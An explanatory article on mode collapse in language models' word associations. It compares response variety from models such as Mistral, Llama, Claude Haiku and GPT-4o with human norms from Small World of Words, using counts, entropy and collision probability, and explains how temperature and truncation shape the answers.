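# Response diversity and mode collapse in language models' word associations, compared with human norms

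## What is a word-association norm, and how is the variety of answers measured?

In word association, a task from psychology, a person sees or hears one word, the cue, and answers with the first word that comes to mind, the response. When a hundred people answer the same cue, one or two words come up often and many others come up once or twice each. A free-association norm is a table showing how many people gave each response to each cue.

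Language models can do the task too. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When researchers put the same cue to a model a hundred times, the answers usually contain far fewer different words than the answers of a hundred people. This narrowing is a case of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few answers where many are acceptable. (The mode, in statistics, is the most common value.)

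Current models show little variety even on simpler requests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, eight times each in separate conversations. "Oak" made up 95% of all the answers, even though there are hundreds of familiar trees. Naming a tree is a narrower task than free association, and the 95% pools all the models, so it reflects both agreement between models and repetition within each model.

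The narrowing matters most to people who want varied answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite two such uses, simulating survey respondents and brainstorming. A model that always gives the most likely answer doesn't help much with either.

### What psychologists use the task for

*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) traces free association to Francis Galton in 1883 and Carl Jung in 1910. The task appeals to researchers because it provides almost no context. In conversation, people choose words to suit the grammar and the listener, but when they respond to a cue word alone, they have little to go on except what it brings to mind. Psychologists therefore treat the answers as evidence of how memory organises word meanings. They link cues to responses in large networks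 and use these to predict how quickly people recognise a word, or how closely related they judge two words to be. Other researchers use the task to study second-language learning and differences between cultures.

Swansea University's *Word Association* page describes two common ways of analysing the answers. One sorts them by how they relate to the cue, for example through similar meaning. The other compares a person's answers with a norm to measure how stereotyped or idiosyncratic they are. Comparisons between models and people mostly use the second method, with a model's answers in place of a person's.

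Researchers studied the spread of answers well before language models. The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative people have flatter "associative hierarchies". According to *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, this means that creative and less creative people rank the common responses to a cue in much the same order, but the top response dominates less among the creative. The study estimates the associative strength of a response by its relative frequency, which in a norm is the share of respondents who gave it. For example, 85% of people answer "brewery" with "beer", so the strength of "beer" is 0.85. The spread of answers also has clinical uses. *Associative Agreement as a Predictor of Naming Ability in Alzheimer's Disease* measured how far 52 healthy elderly people agreed on their responses to 35 cues, in order to relate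 that agreement to patients' ability to name things.

### How Small World of Words collects its answers

Most comparisons with language models take their human data from Small World of Words (SWOW), a volunteer project that collects associations through a website. SWOW has over 12,000 English cues and now runs in 20 languages. Earlier English norms were smaller. The University of South Florida norms cover 5,019 cues, with one response per person, and the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus, from 1968 to 1971, covers 8,400.

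Small World of Words asks visitors to its *Word Association Study* page to "give the first three words that come to mind" for 18 cues, which it estimates will take five minutes. In the English data, each person answered 14 to 18 cues, which the site picked at random from those with the fewest answers so far. Each cue appears at the top of the screen, above three text fields. Participants fill these in order and cannot go back to change an entry, but they can press a button if they don't know the word or have no more responses. They marked about 2.5% of cues as unknown, and left the second response blank 4.3% of the time and the third 9.2%.

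Volunteers supplied the English answers between 2011 and 2018. The current release dates from October 2018. Its processed version holds exactly 100 people's answers for each cue, according to Small World of Words' *Research resources* page. Before release the team removed participants who typed many multi-word answers, repeated themselves across cues, produced too few recognisable English words or knew too few of the cues. It kept answers that occur only once in the whole dataset, which some older norms discard. The volunteers were 36 years old on average, 62% were women, and most of those who stated their education had a university degree. In nearly every comparison that follows, "people" means this group.

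Asking for three responses captures weaker associations that a dominant first answer would otherwise hide. If almost everyone first answers "beer" to "brewery", only the second and third answers show what else the word brings to mind. However, a person's second answer can follow from the first, an effect called chaining. Someone who answers "sun" with "moon" becomes more likely to put "star" next. Researchers who want the most immediate association therefore use only the first response, which they label R1.

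For the same people and cues, the number of different responses depends greatly on whether we count only the first response (R1) or pool all three. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) reports an average of 38.6 different responses per cue for R1 alone. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports 1,389,711 different cue-response pairs across 12,216 cues in the SWOW file that pools all three responses, or about 114 per cue.

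### Putting the task to a language model

A researcher gives a model the task in a prompt, its input text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to these next-token probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens.

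Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) built the best-known counterpart to SWOW this way, in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*. They gave SWOW's cues to three models released in 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each cue, the prompt told the model to "write the first 3 words you associate to it separated by a comma", asked for answers as short as possible, and gave one example, the cue "sea" with the answers "water, beach, sun". They ran this prompt 100 times per cue on each model, which produced more than three million responses from each. They did not report the temperature, and Rodriguez and colleagues asked them for it but could not get it.

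Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, followed the human procedure more closely. Their prompt borrows most of its wording from the SWOW website. Each of their 1,061,729 trials matched one SWOW trial by a native English speaker and began with a persona prompt, which told the model to answer as someone of that participant's age, gender, education and place of origin. They used GPT-4o at temperature 1 and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.6. A model told to answer as a 33-year-old Australian woman responded to the cue "although" with "but; however; yet".

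Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to give each association by asking it the same thing a hundred times. The model has already calculated probabilities, but they are for tokens, and an association is a word. Suppose a model splits "seashell" into "sea" and "shell". The probability of "seashell" is then the probability of "sea" multiplied by the probability that "shell" comes next, while the probability of the answer "sea" is the probability of "sea" multiplied by the probability that the word ends there. Recovering the full distribution of answers would require following every such branch. Xiao and colleagues tried reading the probabilities directly and found that many of the most likely outputs were fragments such as "un" and "ther". Companies that offer closed models also often do not reveal the full probabilities.

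Researchers get around both problems by giving a model the same prompt many times and counting the answers, a method known as Monte-Carlo elicitation. Each independent answer in a fresh conversation is called a run, and a hundred runs take the place of a hundred participants. The substitution is imperfect because participants bring different life experiences to a cue such as "beach", while runs of one model with one prompt differ only in the random draw of tokens.

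The two procedures also differ in smaller ways. A SWOW participant works through a list of cues in one sitting, and earlier answers can influence later ones. *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* tested this with chains of words. In one chain, "parasol" commonly leads to "umbrella", which leads to "rain"; the next cue is then "acid", for which "rain" is again a possible answer. A model that starts a new conversation for each cue has no earlier answers to influence it. The model's prompt includes a worked example, while the instructions on the SWOW site do not. These differences could unintentionally affect variety, because earlier answers that vary from person to person might add to the spread of human answers, and a fixed example might pull all of a model's runs in the same direction.

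### Counting different answers

The simplest measure, variability, is the number of different responses to a cue in a sample of fixed size. The size must be fixed because the count grows as more people answer, and in SWOW it shows no sign of levelling off. The German norm has 55 people per cue and the English one has 100, so a fair comparison requires drawing 55 English answers per cue. Otherwise, the German count could be lower just because fewer people answered. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by running as many model trials for each cue as they had native speakers, between 63 and 100.

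Counts of different responses also depend on how the data are cleaned, including whether "shell" and "shells" count as one answer and how misspellings are handled. Abramski and colleagues merged plural nouns with their singulars and corrected spelling in both the human and model data. They left nonsense responses in because no rule removes them reliably, and each one counts as another different response. For example, one of their datasets contains "printassociatedwordsinputword", and Mistral often answered with "input" or "output", which were words in the prompt.

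A second measure counts the different responses across all cues in the dataset. This total is easy to misread. Different cues prompt different words, so a model with no variety on any single cue can still produce many different responses overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku used 15,275 different responses in the LLM World of Words. The cleaned dataset has 11,545 cues with three responses each, so a model that gave the same three words to a cue on every one of its hundred runs could reach 34,635.

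Rodriguez and colleagues report a real case close to this. They gave 490 SWOW cues to three models 100 times each, at several temperatures. At temperature 0.3, Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, gave an average of only 1.1 different first responses per cue, but 460 different words across all 490 cues.

A model can give more different responses than people in total but fewer per cue. In the same study, Mistral 7B at a temperature of 2 produced 9,749 different first responses across all the cues, against 9,175 from people, but it averaged 33.8 different responses per cue, against 38.4 from people. This is possible because people reused words across more cues. Dividing the number of cue-response pairs by the number of different words shows that people gave each word for about 2.1 cues on average, and Mistral for about 1.7. At that temperature Mistral was probably producing many odd words that appeared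 only once, which raises the total without making its answers to any one cue more like people's.

How varied Llama 3.1 8B's answers look compared with people's depends on the measure. In the LLM World of Words, Llama gave 105,367 different responses and people gave 116,640, so Llama had 90% as many. It had only 66% as many different cue-response pairs, with 770,458 to people's 1,164,026. Counting pairs comes much closer to showing whether a hundred runs give as many answers as a hundred people. The number of different responses is a fair measure of overall vocabulary, but it should never be used alone as evidence of variety.

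### Entropy and the effective number of responses

Counting different answers has its own flaw, because a word given by one person counts as much as a word given by fifty. *Can the Neural Basis of Repression Be Studied in the MRI Scanner?*, a brain-imaging study of free association, gives the standard example of a cue that gets two different responses. The count is two whether the participants split evenly or all but one gave the same response, even though the second group is nearly unanimous.

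Entropy tells the two cases apart. It measures how evenly the responses to a cue are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all answers that were response $i$, and the sum runs over every different response. With base-2 logarithms, $H$ is in bits. If everyone gives the same answer, $H$ is 0. If the answers split evenly between two responses, it is 1 bit. If 99 people give one answer and one person gives another, it is 0.08 bits. The maximum for 100 answers is 6.64 bits, when all of them are different.

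Entropy in bits is hard to interpret because each additional bit doubles the variety. A cue with 4 bits of entropy has twice the variety of a cue with 3 bits, although 4 is only a third greater than 3. Ecologists solved the same problem for species diversity by converting entropy to an effective number. For word associations, the effective number of responses is $2^H$, the number of equally likely responses that would give the same entropy $H$. The even split has 2 effective responses and the group with the lone dissenter has 1.06, which matches the intuition that the second group has hardly more than one answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) applies the same conversion to a language model's next-token probabilities to estimate how many plausible continuations the model has at each step.

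Entropy does not depend on which words the respondents gave, so a model that spread its answers over thirty irrelevant words could match the human entropy for "beach" exactly. Two other kinds of measure test whether the words are ones that people would give. Typicality is how common a model's responses are among people given the same cue, and distance measures compare the model's distribution of answers with the human one.

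### The cue "beach"

Rodriguez and colleagues' results for the cue "beach" illustrate these measures. The study compared human first responses from SWOW with responses from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B, all released in 2023 or 2024 and each run 100 times at temperature 1. People gave 30 different first responses, and 47% of people answered "sand". Mistral gave 17 different responses, with "sand" at 49%. Llama gave 4, with "sand" at 31%. Qwen answered "sand" in all 100 runs.

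The exact entropy would require the count for every response, but these figures are enough to fix limits. Start with people. "Sand" takes 47%, and the other 53% of answers go to 29 words. If they were spread evenly over the 29, each word would have about 1.8%, and the formula gives

$$H = 0.47 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.47} + 0.53 \log_2 \frac{29}{0.53} \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

or about 12 effective responses. Even spreading makes this an upper bound, since any unevenness among the 29 words lowers the entropy, and real answers are never spread so evenly. A lower bound comes from the most lopsided arrangement possible. With 100 respondents, 28 of the words would go to one person each and the remaining word to 25 people, for an entropy of 2.9 bits and 7.3 effective responses. The true human figure lies somewhere between. The same reasoning gives limits for the models.

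| Respondents (100 answers each) | Different first responses | Share answering "sand" | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 47% | 2.9 to 3.6 | 7.3 to 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 49% | 2.0 to 3.0 | 4.1 to 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 31% | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Qwen's answers were far less varied than people's by any of these measures. Mistral gave little more than half as many different answers as people did, but these figures alone cannot prove that its answers were less evenly spread. Its share of "sand" is almost the same as the human share, and the two ranges for the effective number overlap slightly. Llama had a lower share of "sand" than people or the other two models, yet it gave only four different answers, so the share of the top human answer is a poor guide to variety by itself.

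Unlike most cues, "beach" may also have appeared in the prompt's worked example. Rodriguez and colleagues followed the prompting procedure of the LLM World of Words, whose example is "sea" with the answers "water, beach, sun". If they kept it, each model's prompt already contained "beach" alongside three related words, which may have influenced the answers. "Beach" is therefore more useful as an illustration, and averages over hundreds of cues are a better measure of the size of the gap.

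The apparent size of the gap also depends on the measure. Skobelev and colleagues use collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn independently are the same. One divided by this probability is the inverse Simpson index, another kind of effective number, which rare answers affect much less. For the cue "beach", the chance of a match among people's answers is between 23% and 29%, equivalent to 3.5 to 4.3 equally likely answers. For Qwen it is 100%, equivalent to one answer. People are therefore 30 times as varied as Qwen by the plain count, 7 to 12 times by entropy, and about 4 times by collision probability. These ratios differ because the plain count gives full weight to every word that even one person gave, while collision probability depends mostly on how dominant "sand" is.

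Skobelev and colleagues define mode collapse by the ratio of the model's collision probability to that of the population it is meant to represent. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the population. On this definition, a model that always gives the same answer to a cue can be badly wrong about one cue and nearly right about another. Always answering "beach" with "sand" gives a ratio of roughly 4, while always answering "brewery" with "beer" gives at most 1.4, because 85% of people also say "beer".

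## How much less varied are models' associations than people's?

In almost every comparison with a human norm, models give fewer different answers than people, but the gap varies greatly from model to model. In the LLM World of Words, people gave about 1.5 times as many different associations per cue as Llama 3.1 8B, and about 15 times as many as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two results seem to show no gap, but both depend on how the researchers counted.

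### Mistral 7B on every SWOW cue

The earliest of these comparisons is *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms* (2024), in which Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues gave all 12,282 SWOW cues to Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They ran each cue 100 times, asking for three associations each time. Before counting, they corrected spelling and removed nonsense responses. The paper doesn't report the temperature or the prompt's wording.

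Mistral gave 43,993 different responses in total and people gave 134,217, about three times as many. For first responses alone, Mistral gave 23,438 and people gave 64,824. People's responses were more varied even though they gave slightly fewer answers, with 7.6% of their responses missing compared with 4.5% of Mistral's.

The paper's network figures come closer to measuring how varied the answers to a single cue are. Abramski and colleagues linked each cue to its responses and kept only words that occur as both cue and response. After this filtering, the average cue has 87.3 different responses from people and 32 from Mistral. People gave each of their responses to a cue 2.8 times on average, while Mistral gave each of its responses 8.1 times.

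For Mistral 7B, at least, the size of the gap is fairly well established, because later data agree closely with the network figures. In those figures, people gave 2.7 times as many different responses per cue as Mistral. The LLM World of Words (2025) reports a ratio of 2.8. Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted only first responses and set the temperature to 1, found 38.4 different responses per cue for people and 14.5 for Mistral, a ratio of 2.6.

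A model can give few different responses to a cue and still leave out the one people give most often. Mistral did this for "dog", "man" and "woman", though these are only three cues. People most often answer "dog" with "cat", but "cat" was not among Mistral's ten most common responses, where "bark" and "pet" came first. People most often answer "man" with "woman" and "woman" with "man", but neither word was in Mistral's top ten for the other. Its most common response was "human" for "man" and "hair" for "woman".

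The gap also varies by cue. People give fewer different responses to concrete words than to abstract ones. Abramski and colleagues found this pattern in the SWOW data but not in Mistral's answers, so the gap should be wider than average for abstract words.

### Three models in the LLM World of Words

The LLM World of Words repeated the test with Mistral and added Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. After cleaning the data, Abramski and colleagues had 11,545 cues with up to 300 answers per cue, three from each person or model run.

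| Respondents | Answers per cue | Different responses, all cues together | Different associations per cue | Answers per different association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 116,640 | 101 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 290 | 105,367 | 67 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 283 | 41,369 | 36 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 295 | 15,275 | 7 | 44 |

The last two columns are calculated from the number of links in the paper's unfiltered networks. They slightly misstate the variety because the networks merge "dog" leading to "cat" and "cat" leading to "dog" into a single link. The true number of different associations per cue is therefore somewhat higher for all four. Merging can at most halve the number of links, so Haiku gave no more than 14 different associations per cue.

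Across a hundred runs, Haiku gave only about seven different words for a typical cue, when the minimum was three, the same three words on every run. Haiku's total across all cues was about an eighth of the human total, which makes it look more varied than it was on a typical cue.

Nonsense responses are one reason to distrust the total number of different responses. In the 2024 data, the filters removed 0.75% of Mistral's responses, or about 26,000. If these had all been different from one another and had been left in, Mistral's total would have risen from 43,993 to about 70,000, while the average number of different responses per cue would have risen by only about two.

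A nonsense word that a model repeats has the opposite effect. When Mistral answers many unrelated cues with "output", it adds one word to the total but raises the count for each of those cues. The unfiltered 2025 totals also contain nonsense from people. Abramski and colleagues cite a SWOW participant who typed "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations".

The worked example in the prompt may also have narrowed the models' answers, but nobody has measured by how much. The example can't easily explain why Llama gave ten times as many associations per cue as Haiku, because both had the same prompt. That difference must come from the models themselves or from settings such as the unreported temperature.

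*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines associations to three lists of psychological terms, covering personality, social stereotypes and moral values. On all three, people gave fewer responses than the models but used the widest range of words. The study probably adds little independent evidence, because it appears to re-analyse the LLM World of Words. Its models include Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its human data also contain fewer responses than the models' data. It does show that people's associations are more varied on these specialised lists as well as on the full set of cues.

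### GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B

Xiao and colleagues compared people with two larger models by entropy instead of by counts. They calculated the entropy of all the responses to each cue and compared the averages. GPT-4o's entropy was 2.86 bits below people's and Llama 3.1 70B's was 2.91 bits below. As ratios of effective numbers, these differences are

$$2^{2.86} \approx 7.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{2.91} \approx 7.5$$

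The effective number of equally likely responses to a cue was therefore about seven times as large for people as for either model. This ratio is a geometric mean across cues because it was converted from an average difference in bits. It will be much larger on some cues and smaller on cues such as "brewery", where most people agree.

This is the strongest evidence of a large gap in a widely used model. The study matched the number of trials per cue, so unequal sample sizes cannot explain the result. The gap was sevenfold even though the study used varied persona prompts, which might have been expected to make the models' answers more diverse.

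Pooling the three responses could make the gap look smaller than it is for first responses. A model that always gives the same three words has an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and so counts as having three effective responses, while a model that always gives the same first response has only one when first responses are measured alone. In Rodriguez and colleagues' test at temperature 1, Qwen2.5-32B came close to this, with an average of 1.4 different first responses per cue.

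The study's two models differed by only 0.05 bits, or about 3.5% in the effective number. GPT-4o's associations were slightly more varied, but it ran at a higher temperature, so Llama might have matched or passed it at the same temperature.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that temperature may explain part of the gap. They also suspect that safety controls suppress some answers, such as "sex", which is more prominent among people's most frequent responses than among the models'. They doubt that either factor explains much of the difference.

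### Emotional words and ambiguous pictures

Most of this evidence concerns single English words. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, a model built for Slovene, on 40 emotional cues in Slovene. Half the cues were positive, such as "freedom", and half were negative, such as "death". They asked each model what the cue reminded it of and collected three associations per cue. The human answers came from the Slovene branch of SWOW.

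The researchers read through the answers and judged people's to be much richer and more varied than the models'. One person answered *resnica* ("truth") with *ni plenica* ("no diaper"), which rhymes in Slovene and gave the study its title. Another answered "death" with "why are bananas yellow". The models rarely produced anything so unexpected, although Claude invented a word meaning "non-victory" in response to "defeat".

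This is weak evidence about the size of the gap. The Slovene norm has about 60 responses per cue and each model gave three, so people had twenty times as many chances to give an unusual response. The study also doesn't count distinct responses or measure entropy. A model that gave three ordinary words in one run might have given three different words in another.

The models answered negative cues more negatively than people did. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's responses to these cues averaged 0.37, while the three models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.29. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is because the models almost never answered with an opposite, while people often do. Mistral also left out an opposite when it failed to answer "man" with "woman". Leaving out a whole type of association would make a model's answers less varied, though neither study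 measured how much of the gap between models and people this explains.

Using pictures as cues avoids familiar words that could trigger stock answers. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used eight abstract artworks and four Rorschach inkblots, which have no agreed meaning. They showed each of 300 people four of the images and asked for three objects, three concepts and one feeling per image. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B Vision did the same task, with a short persona such as "You are a Republican". The researchers ran each prompt 80 times per image, 20 times at each of four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.

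Both models' answers had lower entropy than people's for objects, concepts and feelings. This held at every temperature tested, and also when the researchers asked people and models to predict how members of a group, such as introverts, would answer.

Unequal sample sizes may exaggerate the difference. In the main results, which use temperature 0.7, each model gave 20 sets of answers per image and persona. About 100 people saw each image, or roughly 50 per group where the groups were equal in size. Small samples tend to give lower entropy, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their entropy comparisons may be sensitive to sample size.

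A second test largely addresses this worry. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini one participant's real answers to three images and asked it to predict that person's answers to the fourth. They repeated this for each participant and each image, so every prompt contained different personal information. The entropy of the model's answers was higher than with simple personas but still well below that of people's answers.

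The paper also measures how many words two sets of answers to the same image shared, on average. Unlike entropy, this average does not systematically rise or fall with the number of sets. People's answers overlapped the least, persona answers overlapped the most, and the predictions based on real answers fell in between. The gap for pictures therefore seems real, but it is hard to compare with the sevenfold gap for words because the paper shows the entropy values only in charts.

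### How much models differ from one another

The studies use different prompts, cues and settings, so it is hard to tell from them which models give more varied associations. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same test. They asked each model for five single-word associations to each of 5,000 common English nouns and repeated this 126 times, for a total of 630 words per noun from each model. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, together about 5% of the probability.

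| Model | Different words per cue | Different words, all cues together |
|---|---|---|
| rnj-1 (8B) | 31.9 | 32,203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 15,395 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.3 | 18,049 |
| phi-4 (14B) | 20.3 | 17,936 |
| Falcon3 10B | 19.8 | 17,027 |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.2) | 19.8 | 18,728 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.4 | 17,395 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.4 | 12,231 |

A model that always gave the same five words would score 5 in the middle column. The most varied model, rnj-1, gave more than twice as many different words per cue as Gemma 2, even though the two are similar in size and received the same instructions. Results for one small open model therefore don't necessarily apply to others.

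The table again shows that totals can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B ranks second by different words per cue but second from last by different words overall. It used a fairly small vocabulary but gave many different words from it for each cue.

Schiekiera and colleagues studied how well a model's answers reflect its internal workings, so they did not compare its variety with people's. In a rough comparison with SWOW, people gave about 101 different associations per cue in 273 answers, while rnj-1 gave 32 in about 620. More answers should produce more different words, which favours the model, yet people still gave about three times as many different associations. However, the cues are not the same, and people in SWOW gave three associations at a time, not five. The low temperature and the truncation rule also limited the models' variety.

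### Where the gap is smallest

Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to people in the LLM World of Words, with 67 different associations per cue compared with 101 for people. This result looks unusual beside other tests of the same model. In Schiekiera and colleagues' data, Llama gave only 26 different words per cue from about twice as many answers. In Rodriguez and colleagues' test at temperature 1, it averaged 6.8 different first responses per cue, compared with 38.4 for people.

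Llama's wide range of answers is most likely due to the settings. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments with the LLM World of Words that the temperature used for it was probably not 1, and a higher temperature would explain the variety. The two teams also ran different versions of the model. The LLM World of Words used a quantised one, in which numbers are rounded to save memory. Without the original settings, it is impossible to tell how much of Llama's variety comes from the model.

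By one count in the same dataset, Llama has more associations than people. Abramski and colleagues built a second set of networks that kept only words found in WordNet, a large database of English, and dropped every association that occurred just once for a cue. This filtering removed 73% of people's associations but only 29% of Llama's, leaving 317,344 from people and 546,866 from Llama.

This reversal happens because much of human variety consists of words that only one person in a hundred gives, and the filter removes them. Among the words that remain, those given at least twice, Llama had more than people did. The paper doesn't report entropy, which gives one-off answers less weight than a plain count does. By that measure, the gap between Llama and people could be smaller or even disappear.

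Even so, most of Llama's extra associations were not human ones. Among words that appear in both filtered networks, 81% of Llama's associations were missing from the human network, compared with 24% of Haiku's. The filter had removed some of these from the human data because only one person gave them. But Haiku's much lower share under the same filter suggests that much of Llama's variety came from answers people seldom give.

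The other exception comes from marketing research. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared 173 American students with six models, including GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The students gave up to four associations for each of five cities, such as Las Vegas and Nashville. The models had to give four adjectives or short phrases, answering as a college student from the same region. For the comparison with people, the researchers chose two settings for each model, a basic prompt at temperature 1 and a longer prompt at temperature 1.8 that was meant to increase variety.

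At high temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above the students on normalised entropy. This measure divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of different words used, $V$:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log_2 V}$$

It therefore measures how evenly words are used, regardless of how many different words there are. Ten words that come up equally often score 1, and so do a thousand. Gemini could score higher than the students while using fewer different words.

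The study also counted individual words instead of whole answers, and the models tended to write longer answers than the students. The longer prompt told the models to be creative, to consider good and bad aspects of the city, and to sample their answers "from the full distribution of possible responses", while the students had no such instructions. The result shows that one model can spread its words very evenly when instructed to, but not that it matches people on the ordinary task.

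Newer models used more different words in this study, but that is not clear evidence that their responses were more varied. Averaged over word association and two sentence-completion tasks, with other settings held equal, GPT-5.1 used about 400 more different words per set of responses than GPT-3.5. But it also wrote about 34 more words per response, and longer responses naturally contain more different words.

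GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, both from November 2025, are the newest models in any of these comparisons. No published study appears to have tested a model from 2026 against a human word-association norm. Parikh's census of one-word answers suggests that models' answers still lack variety, but it cannot show how large the gap between models and people in free association is now.

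## What does raising the temperature do to the answers?

Raising the temperature makes a model give a wider range of answers, but many of the extra answers are words that people rarely or never give.

At each step, a model calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the logit $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

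$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$, the probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Since $e^{z_i/T}$ is the same as $(e^{z_i})^{1/T}$, the probability at any other temperature is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, and for any two tokens

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

Raising the temperature shrinks the ratios between tokens' probabilities, and lowering it increases them, but neither changes which tokens are more likely. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 10 times as likely at temperature 2 and more than four million times as likely at 0.3.

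Raising the temperature doesn't change which tokens are more probable than others, so it can't correct every difference from human answers. Mistral 7B, for example, responded to "dog" with "bark" more often than with "cat", the most common human answer. If each of these words is a single token, no temperature can make "cat" a more common first answer than "bark".

### Answers longer than one token

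The rule is exact for one token and only approximate for anything longer. Take a word made of token $a$ followed by token $b$. The software applies the temperature separately at each step, so the probability of the word is

$$P_T(ab) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{Z} \times \frac{p(b \mid a)^{1/T}}{Z_a}$$

Here $Z$ and $Z_a$ are the sums that make the probabilities at each step add up to 1. The numerator is still the word's original probability raised to the power $1/T$. But $Z_a$ depends on the first token, so words with different first tokens can have different denominators, and their order can change.

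For example, suppose a model starts its answer with "sea" 40% of the time and with "sand" or "water" 30% of the time each. After "sea" it adds "shell" 80% of the time and otherwise stops, while "sand" and "water" are always complete words. At temperature 1, "seashell" is the most common answer, at 32% compared with 30% for "sand". At temperature 2, "seashell" drops to 24% and "sand" rises to 32%. "Seashell" becomes less common because it takes two draws, and the higher temperature makes both "sea" and "shell" less likely.

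Three-word answers depart further from the rule because the model's later associations depend on its earlier ones. An odd first word, sampled at a high temperature, changes the probabilities of every word after it. Studies that analyse only the first response avoid most of this problem.

### What happens to the unlikely tokens

A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them would make no sense as an answer to a given cue. Each of these tokens is extremely unlikely, but their combined probability becomes substantial as the temperature rises.

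Suppose four sensible words have probabilities of 0.899, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 at temperature 1. The remaining 0.001 goes in equal parts to 100,000 other tokens, the tail of the distribution. Each tail token then has a probability of one in a hundred million. The formula gives these shares at other temperatures:

| | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | 99.99% | 89.9% | 55.1% | 8.3% |
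| Second word | 0.01% | 6.0% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Third word | under 0.01% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Fourth word | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| All 100,000 tail tokens | almost 0% | 0.1% | 27% | 87% |
| Expected different answers in 100 runs | 1 | 4 | 31 | 90 |

Temperature 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the total to 1. The square root of one in a hundred million is one in ten thousand, so the 100,000 tokens in the tail add up to 10. The square roots of the four sensible words' probabilities add up to only 1.47, so after rescaling the tail has 87% of the probability.

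The last row shows why a count of different answers can mislead. At temperature 1.5, this imaginary model would give about 31 different answers in 100 runs, not far below the average of 38 for people's first responses in SWOW. But about 27 of the 31 would be arbitrary tokens, and the model would still have only four sensible answers.

Even if the 100,000 tokens shared only one millionth of the probability at temperature 1, they would make up about 18% of the draws at temperature 2. This assumes they share it equally, which is the worst case. In a real model, some tail tokens are far more likely than others, so the tail's total probability grows more slowly than in this example.

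### Cutting off the tail

Software usually limits the damage from high temperatures by discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one, a step called truncation. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

In the example, a top-k of 50 keeps the four sensible words and 46 tail tokens. At temperature 2, those 46 tokens make up only 0.3% of the draws, and the most likely word accounts for 64%. With top-k, a high temperature can therefore spread the answers over the four sensible words without producing much nonsense.

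Top-p works well at temperature 1 but fails at temperature 2. With top-p at 0.9, the most likely word at temperature 1 has just under 90% of the probability, so top-p keeps the top two words and discards the rest. At temperature 2, the four sensible words together have only 13%, so top-p has to keep about 88,500 of the tail tokens to reach 90%.

Real models behave much like this. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens each rule kept while ten open models wrote long texts. Top-p at 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2.

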